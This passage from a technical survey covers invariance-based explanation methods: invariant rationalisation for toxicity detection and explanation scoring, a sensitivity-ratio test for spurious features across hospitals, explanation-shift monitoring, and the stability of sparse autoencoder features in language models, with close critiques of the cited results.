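However, the criterion assumes that the label is independent of everything else given the core words, which is false when a spurious feature is an effect of the label. Chang and colleagues give a toy example in which a cause and an effect of the label both agree with it 90% of the time. In the first environment, the two features are interchangeable in the joint distribution, so removing either one changes the prediction equally. No criterion computed from that environment alone can identify the cause.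 A second environment can distinguish them if the cause is more or less common there. A shift from 50% to 60% is enough in principle, but the calculation used for the breweries gives a gap of less than 0.002 bits.

Researchers have also extended invariant selection to graphs, such as molecules, where the rationale is a subgraph. According to *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025), some methods create environments by intervening on the training data, while another infers them from the part of the graph that the generator rejected. Some work on graphs also changes the condition. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025), for example, states the objective as making the selected representation itself independent of the environment. This objective would reject the cause in the toy example because the cause is more common in the second environment,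 even though its relation to the label never changes.

### Toxic tweets

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) applied INVRAT to toxicity detection in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*. Toxicity detectors often flag harmless tweets that mention a minority group or use African American English. They trained on 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets and defined environments in two ways. The lexical version sorted tweets by whether they contained identity terms or offensive words from a list, and the dialect version by the dialect that a topic model assigned. The table shows the share of non-toxic tweets that each detector wrongly flagged, averaged over three runs.

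| Detector | Inoffensive identity terms | Offensive identity terms | Other offensive words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.4% | 81.0% | 63.4% | 16.9% |
| Listed words deleted | 18.3% | 78.6% | 61.7% | 18.7% |
| INVRAT, lexical | 3.4% | 76.2% | 61.1% | 19.6% |
| INVRAT, dialect | 3.4% | 71.4% | 57.9% | 14.0% |

Deleting the listed words more than doubled the false alarms for inoffensive identity terms, while both versions of INVRAT cut them by more than half. The overall F1 score fell only from 91.7 to 91.0. But the lexical version flagged more harmless tweets in African American English than the ordinary detector did, so the choice of environments determined which group benefited.

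Two details weaken the evidence. Chuang and colleagues say they chose INVRAT's checkpoints partly for their low false-alarm rates, but don't mention doing the same for the ordinary detector. The false-alarm rates for offensive identity terms could also have come from as few as 14 harmless tweets. If so, the largest improvement in those rates is only one or two fewer false alarms.

The rationales were sometimes unhelpful. For obviously harmless tweets, such as one about a shark washed up in a street after a cyclone, the generator tended to select no words, and the predictor classified them as "non-toxic".

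### Scoring written explanations

A free-text rationale is a written explanation of an answer. Researchers usually score it by how much it helps a model predict that answer, so an explanation that merely restates the answer gets a high score. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses an invariance penalty to prevent this.

RORA first trains a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone and uses integrated gradients to find the words that give the answer away. A language model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and each set of rewritten explanations becomes an environment. In these environments the giveaway words no longer reliably match the true answer, while the rest of the explanation stays mostly the same. RORA then trains an evaluator on all the environments with the IRMv1 penalty. The score is the average log-probability the evaluator gives the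 correct answer when it reads the explanation, minus the average from a baseline model that sees only the question.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the scores were:

| Explanation | RORA | Without RORA's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | 0.505 |
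| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.673 |

The last column removes the word detection, the rewriting and the penalty together, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributes. A separate test suggests that it does contribute, because the scores for the facts with and without the answer converged as $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 20. Values above 100 pushed all the scores towards zero. For individual explanations written by four language models, RORA's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings, against 0.05 for an earlier metric. RORA measures whether an explanation supports the answer with new information, not whether it describes how the model that wrote it reached the answer.

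### Why invariance fits this kind of explanation better

Explaining an IRM-trained model with a method such as LIME is a separate step from training it. Selective rationalisation removes this step because the rationale, which serves as the explanation, is the predictor's only input. Any invariance condition on that input therefore also applies to the explanation.

The design can also make the explanation more stable under retraining. An unpenalised generator would select the palate word if trained on the two original breweries, but the smell word if trained on breweries where the palate word matched in 60% and 70% of reviews. With a large enough $\lambda$, the generator selects the smell word in both cases.

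The guarantee covers only the predictor, though. The generator reads the whole text and can encode the label in its choice of words. Suppose that every review contains a comma and a full stop. The generator could read the smell word, then select the comma if the word is "fragrant" and the full stop if it is "musty". The predictor would be right in 80% of reviews at both breweries, with the same loss as before and no gap. INVRAT's objective would therefore score this code the same as selecting the smell word itself, even though the resulting explanation is a punctuation mark. The empty rationales for harmless tweets may have worked the same way, with the absence of selected words indicating the label.

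Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that a generator can create such correlations even in clean data. In one of their examples, RNP's entire rationale for a positive review of a beer's appearance is a full stop. They also trained a predictor on a random 10% of each text, and it reached about 95% training accuracy. A predictor trained on full texts scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The 95% is probably due largely to memorisation, since the first predictor did much worse on new data.

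Their remedy adds an attacker that looks for fragments of a text that make the predictor choose the wrong class. The predictor then learns to treat those fragments as uninformative. This addresses a problem that INVRAT does not solve, and the attack needs no environments.

### What the condition leaves open

INVRAT can't explain a classifier that is already in use. A bank that replaced its model with an INVRAT model would get explanations of the new model's decisions, but not the old one's. Keeping the old model and training only a generator against it wouldn't solve this. If the old model relied on palate words, the invariance penalty would push the generator towards smell words, which that model doesn't use.

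Other methods examine an existing model without changing it. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) freezes a classifier of tissue images and trains a selector to test whether a few image tiles are enough to recover its decisions. *UNMASK* (2026) edits a suspected shortcut out of a text and measures whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. Neither requires the selected features to be invariant, so both can show that a model relies on a spurious feature.

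The penalty also averages over all inputs. If the generator in the brewery example selected the palate word in a random 2% of reviews, the gap would be about 0.001 bits. Even at $\lambda=10$, correcting those reviews would improve the objective by only 0.01 bits, so an imperfect training run could easily leave them uncorrected. Readers of those reviews would see a spurious word as the explanation, even though the model almost satisfies the condition.

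The condition also does not require similar texts to receive similar rationales. If a review describes the smell in two equally informative sentences, the generator can select the first sentence in that review and the second in a near copy without changing the gap. The 20-word version of INVRAT makes such switches likely when two passages have similar scores, because it selects the single block that starts at the highest-scoring position.

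Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, tested five rationale models on five datasets by searching for meaningless phrases that, when inserted into the text, would change the rationale but not the prediction. In one beer review, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but made the rationale plainly wrong. The models were generally vulnerable, and neither BERT encoders nor training on human-annotated rationales reliably protected them. The attacks inserted up to 25 words, a larger change than is usually considered in neighbour stability. INVRAT was not among the five models, but its penalty compares environments, so it does not train the generator to resist such insertions.

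## Testing for spurious features by how attributions vary across environments

A hospital that already uses a model can no longer train it with an invariance penalty, but it can run the model on data from other hospitals and compare the results. *From Training to Deployment*, by Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, proposes finding spurious features this way, with a statistic called the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio. The paper's opening example is a readmission model that is 88% accurate at its own hospital and 62% accurate at a partner. The model had learned to use the day of the week, because triage at the first hospital concentrated severe cases on weekends.

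### Swapping in values from a reference environment

The method picks one environment as a reference. To test feature $j$ in another environment $e$, it replaces each patient's value of that feature with a random value from the reference environment, leaves the other features alone, and records how far the model's output moves. The average size of that movement is the sensitivity:

$$\text{CSR}_j(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x_{-j},x'_j)-f(x)|\,\big].$$

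Here $x$ is a patient from environment $e$, $x'_j$ is the value from the reference environment, and $x_{-j}$ stands for the patient's other features. The ratio is the squared coefficient of variation of these sensitivities, meaning their variance divided by their squared mean:

$$\text{NSR}_j=\frac{\text{Var}_e[\text{CSR}_j(e)]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_e[\text{CSR}_j(e)]\big)^2}.$$

The variance and mean cover every environment except the reference. If the swaps change the output by the same amount in all of them, the ratio is zero, and Vlontzos and colleagues classify the feature as causal. If the ratio is positive, they classify it as spurious.

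Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 1 to each of two features, blood pressure and a scanner reading, each with a standard deviation of 1. Blood pressure has the same distribution at all three hospitals. The scanner at the second hospital reads 1 unit higher than the one at the reference hospital, and the scanner at the third reads 2 units higher.

| Feature | Sensitivity, second hospital | Sensitivity, third hospital | Ratio |
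|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure (core) | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Scanner reading (spurious) | 1.40 | 2.10 | 0.04 |

The scanner's sensitivities have a mean of 1.75 and lie 0.35 on either side of it, so the ratio is $0.35^2/1.75^2$, or 0.04.

### The theorem

Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the ratio separates the two kinds of feature perfectly if the data follow a particular linear model:

$$X_C\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_C,\Sigma_C),\qquad X_S=\Gamma X_C+\beta_e\mathbf{1}+\xi,\qquad Y=w_C^\top X_C+\varepsilon.$$

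The core features $X_C$ have the same normal distribution in every environment and determine the label $Y$ up to noise. The spurious features $X_S$ depend on the core features through the matrix $\Gamma$, and environment $e$ shifts all of them by the same amount $\beta_e$. The noise terms $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent of everything else.

The theorem also assumes that the core features vary and that the predictor is linear, with a non-zero weight on every feature. The distances $|\beta_e-\beta_{\text{ref}}|$ between each environment's shift and the reference's must not all be equal, which is possible only with at least three environments. Under these conditions, the ratio is zero for every core feature and positive for every spurious one.

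In the proof, replacing the value $x_j$ of one feature with $x'_j$ in a linear model changes the output by $w_j(x'_j-x_j)$. The sensitivity is therefore $|w_j|\,\delta_j(e)$, where $\delta_j(e)$ is the average distance between a value from environment $e$ and a value from the reference. The weight multiplies both the standard deviation and the mean of the sensitivities, so it cancels in their ratio, which depends only on the $\delta_j(e)$.

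For a core feature, both values come from the same normal distribution. Their average distance is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13 standard deviations, in every environment, so the variance is zero. For a spurious feature whose shift differs from the reference's by $a$, the average distance is

$$\delta(a)=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-a^2/(4\sigma^2)}+a\,\text{erf}\Big(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

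where erf is the error function, which climbs from 0 towards 1. When one differentiates this expression, two terms cancel and leave $\text{erf}(a/2\sigma)$, which is positive whenever $a$ is. A larger shift therefore always gives a larger sensitivity, and unequal distances give a positive variance.

With finite samples, the ratio for a core feature is never exactly zero, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples per environment. The error in a spurious feature's ratio shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest setting a threshold by shuffling the environment labels many times and seeing how large a ratio arises by chance.

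### What the cancelled weight implies

Vlontzos and colleagues present the cancellation as a strength, because the test can detect a spurious feature even if the model gives it little weight. But it also means that the ratio contains no information about how far a linear model relies on the feature. A model with a weight of 5 on the scanner reading and a model with a weight of 0.001 both get 0.04. One could work out the ratio from the hospitals' scanner readings without having the model at all. (If the weight is exactly zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero.)

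For linear models, then, the ratio compares the distribution of a feature between environments. It can't show what a trained model relies on, which was the question that motivated it. The raw sensitivities do depend on the weight (with a weight of 0.001 they would be 0.0014 and 0.0021), so a user who wanted to know whether the scanner matters to the model would have to look at those.

The synthetic experiments have the same problem, more severely. In the data model above, the label depends only on the core features, so the spurious features add nothing once the model has the core ones. Least squares on enough pooled data gives them a weight of zero. In a finite sample, noise gives them small weights, and the ratio still flags them. An engineer who acted on the result would remove features that the model hardly uses.

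Vlontzos and colleagues also tried five kinds of model, from least squares to a neural network, on data with four core and four spurious features. All five separated the two groups almost perfectly. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, was between 0.53 and 0.61 for every pair of models. If two rankings agree on the groups but order the features at random within each group, $\tau$ averages 0.57, so the models seem to have agreed on the groups but hardly at all on the order within them. The two linear models' weights cancel, so identical draws should have given them identical rankings. Their $\tau$ was 0.61, presumably because the random replacement values were drawn afresh.

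The theorem can also fail for nonlinear models. Suppose the model multiplies blood pressure by the scanner reading, and treat the two as independent with means of zero at the reference hospital. Swapping a patient's blood pressure changes the output in proportion to the scanner reading, which is larger at the third hospital than at the second. Blood pressure, the core feature, gets a ratio of 0.07 and the scanner reading, the spurious feature, gets 0.04, so the core feature looks more spurious.

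### Core features that shift and spurious features that don't

Unlike IRM, the theorem requires the distribution of each core feature to stay the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that methods that look for features with matching distributions across environments can enforce "the wrong type of invariance". Their reason was Example 1, where the distribution of the core feature $X_1$ changes with $s$.

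Using the ratio leads to the mistake they describe. In three environments from Example 1, with $s=1$ as the reference and $s=4$ and $s=9$ as the others, the average distances for $X_1$ are 1.78 and 2.52, which gives a ratio of 0.029. For the spurious $X_2$ they are 2.76 and 3.74, which gives 0.023. Both ratios are positive, and the core feature $X_1$ has the larger one.

Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can misclassify core features when hospitals treat different kinds of patients. They recommend first checking that the averages of the suspected core features are stable. That check requires a list of those features, which the test is supposed to provide.

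The opposite error is also possible. In Colored MNIST, only the relation between colour and label changes between environments, and each colour appears in about half of the images in every environment. For a linear model that takes colour as an input, swapping in colours from another environment therefore changes the output by the same average amount in every environment. The ratio is close to zero, so the test classifies colour as a core feature. The calculation doesn't use labels, so a change in the relation between a feature and the label can't affect it.

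| Feature | IRM's condition | Ratio for a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Core, same distribution everywhere | met | zero |
| Core, distribution shifts | met | usually positive |
| Spurious, distribution shifts | not met | usually positive |
| Spurious, same distribution everywhere | not met | zero |

Applied researchers have begun to label features this way. *Stable Time Series Prediction of Enterprise Carbon Emissions Based on Causal Inference* (2026) scores how stable each variable is across regions, industries and policies, using the consistency of gradients and a measure of mutual information. It classes a variable as "causally stable" if the score is at least 0.65 and as a spurious correlation if the score is below 0.45. With a score based on gradients alone, every feature of a linear model would count as stable, including spurious ones such as $X_2$ in the pooled rule.

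### Environments that hide a spurious feature

Even when the core features don't shift, some sets of environments are unsuitable for this test. The ratio needs at least two environments besides the reference, because a single number has no variance. If all the shifts are equally far from the reference, the sensitivities are equal and the ratio is zero, however large the shifts are.

Small shifts are also hard to detect, because the ratio falls with the fourth power of the shift when the shift is small compared with the feature's spread. Halving the scanner's shifts to 0.5 and 1 lowers the ratio from 0.04 to 0.006, and shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 lower it to 0.000014. In the experiments, sampling noise alone gave the core features ratios of around 0.0001 with 5,000 samples per environment, so a spurious feature with shifts this small would be undetectable.

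Mixed features cause a similar loss. If a feature is a fraction $\alpha$ core and $1-\alpha$ spurious, its ratio falls in proportion to $(1-\alpha)^4$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A blood test that mostly measures the disease but partly reflects the laboratory could therefore be mistaken for a core feature.

Vlontzos and colleagues checked these predictions on synthetic data. They scored the ratio by its AUC, which here is the probability that a random spurious feature gets a higher ratio than a random core one. With five or more environments and shifts at least as large as the spread, the AUC was 1.00 in all 30 runs, even with only 200 samples per environment. The results for particular sets of shifts were as follows, with the reference environment listed first:

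| Shifts | Equal distances? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | only one | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, −1 | yes | 0.58 |
| 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 | yes | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, −0.4 | no | 1.00 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | no | 1.00 |

When the shifts in the second row were five times as large, the AUC fell to 0.32, which is worse than guessing. Both kinds of feature then have a true ratio of zero, so only sampling noise separates them. A large shift makes the average distance large compared with its noise, so the estimated ratios of the spurious features fall below those of the core features.

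### The comparison with IRM

Vlontzos and colleagues argue that the ratio and IRM complement each other, because each can detect shifts that the other misses. Their version of IRM tests one feature at a time, predicting the label as 1.0 times the feature with no intercept. Its penalty measures how much the gradient of the error varies between environments. In their data model, with core features centred on zero, the penalty is zero for core features and $4\,\text{Var}_e[\beta_e^2]$ for spurious ones. The penalty therefore depends on the squares of the shifts, while the ratio depends on their distances from the reference.

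They constructed one set of shifts to defeat each method, with the third environment as the reference. They also tested a simplified version of invariant causal prediction, an older method, which tests for intercepts that vary between environments. The table gives the average AUC over 50 runs.

| Shifts | Ratio | IRM penalty | Invariant causal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
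| −1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

In the first row, both distances from the reference are 1, so the ratio can't detect the spurious features, but the IRM penalty can because the squared shifts are 1, 1 and 0. In the second row, the distances are 2 and 0, but the squared shifts are all 1, so the IRM penalty shouldn't detect the spurious features. It still scored 0.87, which Vlontzos and colleagues attribute to sampling noise that differs between core and spurious features. They say the ratio avoids this problem, although its score of 0.32 when the distances are equal seems to have a similar cause.

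Both failures are easy to repair by changing the reference environment. For the shifts 1, −1 and 0, using the first environment as the reference instead of the third gives distances of 2 and 1. A spurious feature with unit spread then gets a ratio of 0.04, as the scanner did. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying every reference and keeping the highest ratio. With three or more environments, at least one reference gives unequal distances unless all the shifts are identical, so this version would detect both sets of shifts, given enough data.

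The IRM penalty fails to detect the shifts −1, 1 and 1 only because it has no intercept. The average label for a given value $x$ of a spurious feature is proportional to $x-\beta_e$, so it differs between the first environment and the other two. IRM as defined compares these averages and would reject the feature, provided it predicts the label at all. However, the best single multiplier is the same for a shift of −1 as for a shift of 1. The failure therefore comes from the single-multiplier approximation, as does the one that Kamath and colleagues found with two bits.

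### Bicycles and wine

Vlontzos and colleagues also tested the ratio on two public datasets, using domain knowledge to decide which features are core. In the bike-sharing data, they treated 8 of the 12 features as core, including temperature, humidity and hour of the day. The other four are season, month, weekday and year. In the wine-quality data, they treated 6 of the 11 as core. The environments were five groups of months for the bike data, and combinations of wine type and density for the wine data.

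The main score is precision at 7, the share of core features among the seven that a method ranks as most likely to be core. A random ranking would get 0.67 on the bike data and 0.55 on the wine data. LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero, served as a baseline.

| Method | Bikes: precision at 7 | Bikes: AUC | Wine: precision at 7 | Wine: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
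| Random ranking | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Ratio, linear model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Ratio, SHAP | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Ratio, permutation | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| LASSO | 0.58 | 0.51 | – | – |

The best score on the bikes data corresponds to an average of 5.25 core features in the top seven, compared with 4.67 for a random ranking. Vlontzos and colleagues describe this as recovering six of the eight core features, but six would be a precision of 0.86, and about 15% of random rankings get at least that many. They also stress that the ratio beats LASSO by 17 points, but LASSO did worse than chance. They report that their significance test classified 10 of the 12 features correctly, with four errors. Four errors would leave eight correct, the same number as calling every feature core.

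The linear version, which the theorem covers, was at chance on the bike data. The permutation version did better, but it trains a separate random forest in each environment, so it doesn't test one fixed model. It also shuffles each feature within its own environment, so a shift in the feature's average makes no difference. In the hospital example, the scanner reading would score the same at every hospital, just like blood pressure. SHAP has the same limitation if each environment supplies its own background data. Something other than the effect in the proof raised these versions above chance on the bike data.

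The SHAP version was sensitive to tuning too. Its precision was 0.66 with forests that explained 95% of the variation within each environment, and it reached 0.75 only after Vlontzos and colleagues restricted the forests to explain about 75%.

Temperature is also a problem, because it counts as core but its average shifts by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between the groups of months. The theorem requires the core features not to shift, so in theory the ratio should classify temperature as spurious. Vlontzos and colleagues nevertheless say the data meet this requirement, citing the stable distributions of hour and working day. Weekday doesn't count as core, but the ratio should classify it as core because Mondays are about equally common in every group of months.

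### Comparing whole distributions of attributions

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares attributions between datasets without claiming to identify spurious features. It defines an explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of a fixed model's attributions on its training data and on new data. Such a shift is a failure of environment stability, measured on all the attributions at once.

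Their detector computes SHAP attributions for held-out data from the training distribution and for the new data, then trains a second classifier to predict from the attributions alone which dataset each case came from. If that classifier does no better than chance, there is no evidence of a shift. If it does better, its coefficients show which features' attributions changed.

Mougan Navarro's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, develops the method further and illustrates what it can and can't detect. In one experiment, two inputs each keep the same distribution, but the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each input separately miss the change, while tests on the SHAP attributions of a model that multiplies the inputs clearly detect it. In another, an input that the model doesn't use shifts by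 1, and neither the attributions nor the predictions change, so a test on attributions has the advantage of ignoring an irrelevant shift. This advantage can disappear if the model gives the input a small non-zero weight, because a test that doesn't depend on scale would detect the shift in the attributions as easily as in the input.

A third example shows why an explanation shift is not evidence of a spurious feature. The label is $X_1+X_2$ plus noise in both datasets, so both features are core, and the model has learned to predict $X_1+X_2$. In the training data $X_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $X_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data the ranges are reversed. The model is as accurate as before and its predictions have the same distribution, but with the training data as background, the average SHAP attribution rises by 1 for $X_1$ and falls by 1 for $X_2$.

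The detector also misses the kind of change that makes a feature spurious. If the relation between the inputs and the label changes but the distribution of the inputs doesn't, a fixed model produces the same attributions as before. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method therefore can't predict a loss of accuracy. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) adds that earlier work on such detectors used only tabular data and didn't test whether the alarm comes before the model fails.

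The method monitored changes in the data well, but not always better than simpler methods. When Mougan Navarro gradually increased the correlation between two inputs, the method's score had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, compared with 0.97 for a distance between the distributions of predictions and 0.18 for a classifier trained on the raw inputs. The last comparison favours the method, because a linear classifier can't detect a change in correlation from the raw inputs. When people from a group absent from the training data made up a growing share of a census dataset, the correlation was 0.98 for the method and 0.99 for a standard test on the inputs.

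Both studies used US census data, training models on Californians in 2014 and applying the detector to other states in 2018. For predicting long commutes, the 2023 paper found the largest explanation shift in Puerto Rico, driven mainly by citizenship. For the same task, the thesis found the largest shift in Kansas and highlighted place of birth, race and working hours. A user deciding which features to investigate would get different answers from the two studies.

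### Explanations from one harvest to the next

In *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) tested whether an explanation built from past data reappears in a later year. They used maize field trials, with 16 measures of heat, water and other growing conditions as features. For each year from 2019 to 2023, they built one explanation from the five preceding years and another from that year's data. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the explanations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Because they fitted new models each time, the similarity measures retraining stability and environment stability together.

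Explanations of a field's average yield carried over well, with a median similarity of 0.83. For 2024, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi fixed a forecast of 0.83 in advance and observed 0.81. They also explained a finer quantity, namely how strongly yield in a field depends on the genetic make-up of the plants. There the median was only 0.30, even though resampling the data from a single period gave consistent explanations:

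| Year | Similarity on resampled data from one period | Similarity between past and new year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2021 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.36 |
| 2022 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2023 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.18 |

An auditor who only resampled one period's data would have judged all four explanations stable. The choice of environments also affected the results. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi split the fields at random instead of by year, the similarity for the genetic effect rose from 0.30 to 0.51. Random splits mix the years together, which hides much of the variation a future harvest would bring.

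Explanations of the grain's moisture carried over well for both the field average (0.91) and the genetic effect (0.86), so the instability wasn't inevitable. The instability also doesn't show that any of the 16 features is spurious. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi list changing conditions, refitting and estimation error as possible causes, and the 2024 data covered only 22 fields.

Even the stable explanations of average yield contained reversals. In 2024, water during grain filling had a strong positive effect (+0.89), although a negative one had been expected. Extra water could help in a dry year and do harm in a wet one even if the plants' underlying response to water stayed the same. A linear explanation fitted to each year would then change sign, and a stability test would reject a core feature.

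## Whether the criterion carries over to language models

The maize study explained yield in terms of 16 named inputs. The numbers inside a language model have no names, and a single one often responds to several unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

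$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}.$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at one position in a text, $z$ holds the strength of each feature there, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each feature has a direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$, and an active feature adds its direction to the reconstruction. Another language model reads passages in which the feature is active and describes what they have in common. A feature explanation therefore consists of a direction and a description, and either can be unstable.

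### No label to predict

IRM's constraint compares classifiers by how well they predict a label, but an autoencoder only reproduces its own input. Treating the activations as the label doesn't help, because an autoencoder with perfect reconstruction would have zero error in every environment. No other decoder could do better in any of them, so it would satisfy the constraint whatever features it used. A feature can also be spurious only relative to a label. For example, a feature that responds to Italian surnames may be useful for guessing nationality but misleading for guessing profession.

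Environments are missing too, since autoencoders usually train on one large pool of text. Reasoning datasets also don't come divided into groups of logically equivalent problems, so *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) constructs its own environments.

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, remove the need for a label by requiring the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. Their method still needs environments. The new condition would also be a poor test of feature explanations, because a feature for program code is active more often on GitHub than on Wikipedia and would fail it even if the feature's description were correct on both.

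IRM can work on a language model's activations when someone supplies the labels and the environments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations of DistilBERT, a small language model. They tested three text datasets, each with three ways a shortcut can arise, and varied the shortcut's strength between two training environments. When the test data reversed the shortcut, IRM outperformed ERM in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, it scored 2 to 12 points lower than ERM. However, the researchers built the environments to expose the shortcut, and they report that an earlier study using natural genres of text as environments found little benefit.

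Someone could train the same kind of classifier on an autoencoder's features. IRM would then favour features with a stable relation to the one label the classifier predicts, but it wouldn't test whether the features' descriptions were right.

### Whether the same features come back

Researchers have mostly measured whether a second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, finds the same features. The largest of these studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. It counts a feature as reappearing in another run if some feature there points in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). It calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

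| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Learned thresholds | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero. Allowing more active features improved the reconstruction but made the features less reproducible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same pattern, with about 64% of features stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and almost none at $k=256$. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since an autoencoder with learned thresholds explained as much variance as the best TopK version in the table and had a third as many unstable features.

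Most of what the autoencoder captures reappears when it is retrained from a new initialisation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the language model's next-word predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones harmed both much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Their descriptions mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

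Together, the unstable features span much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Similarly, when the hospital stored one measurement in two columns, the individual weights depended on the random start but their sum did not. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always reappeared.

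Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, pair the features of two runs one to one and average the similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A')=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,a'_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|}.$$

The vectors $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the feature directions in the two dictionaries, $n$ is the number of features, and $M$ ranges over all possible pairings. TopK autoencoders reached about 0.80. An average of 0.80 could mean that most features match exactly and the rest hardly at all, or that every feature is about 37 degrees away from its match. In the second case, every feature would count as reappearing under the 0.7 threshold.

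Runs with a higher score also tended to produce more similar descriptions. But a feature can be accurate without being reproducible. When Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 features to recover 80 true ones, the learned features matched the true ones at 0.95 but matched each other across runs at only 0.77. With so many spare features, different runs learned different, equally good versions.

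### Agreement between seeds

These studies measure how stable features are when the autoencoder is retrained on the same language model. They don't show whether a feature would survive retraining the language model itself.

They also do not compare environments. All 96 of the GPT-2 autoencoders were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Suppose that "nurse" nearly always appears with "she" in that text. Every run might then learn one feature that responds to both words. That feature would count as perfectly stable, but its stability would be as uninformative as that of the pooled rule in Example 1. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that an intervention on a feature linking gender and profession might fail in texts where the two are no longer correlated.

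Reproducibility between seeds is still a useful check because it can expose failures that the features' descriptions don't reveal. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features were stable between seeds, yet their descriptions could still score highly on the usual automatic test.

### Scoring the descriptions

That automatic test asks a language model to predict, from the description alone, where a feature will be active. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how far the resulting scores depend on arbitrary choices. They took about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

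$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table covers two of the four scores in the study. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the feature's strength at every word or word fragment, while in detection it only predicts whether the feature is active in a passage.

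| What changed | Simulation: Pythia, Apertus | Detection: Pythia, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

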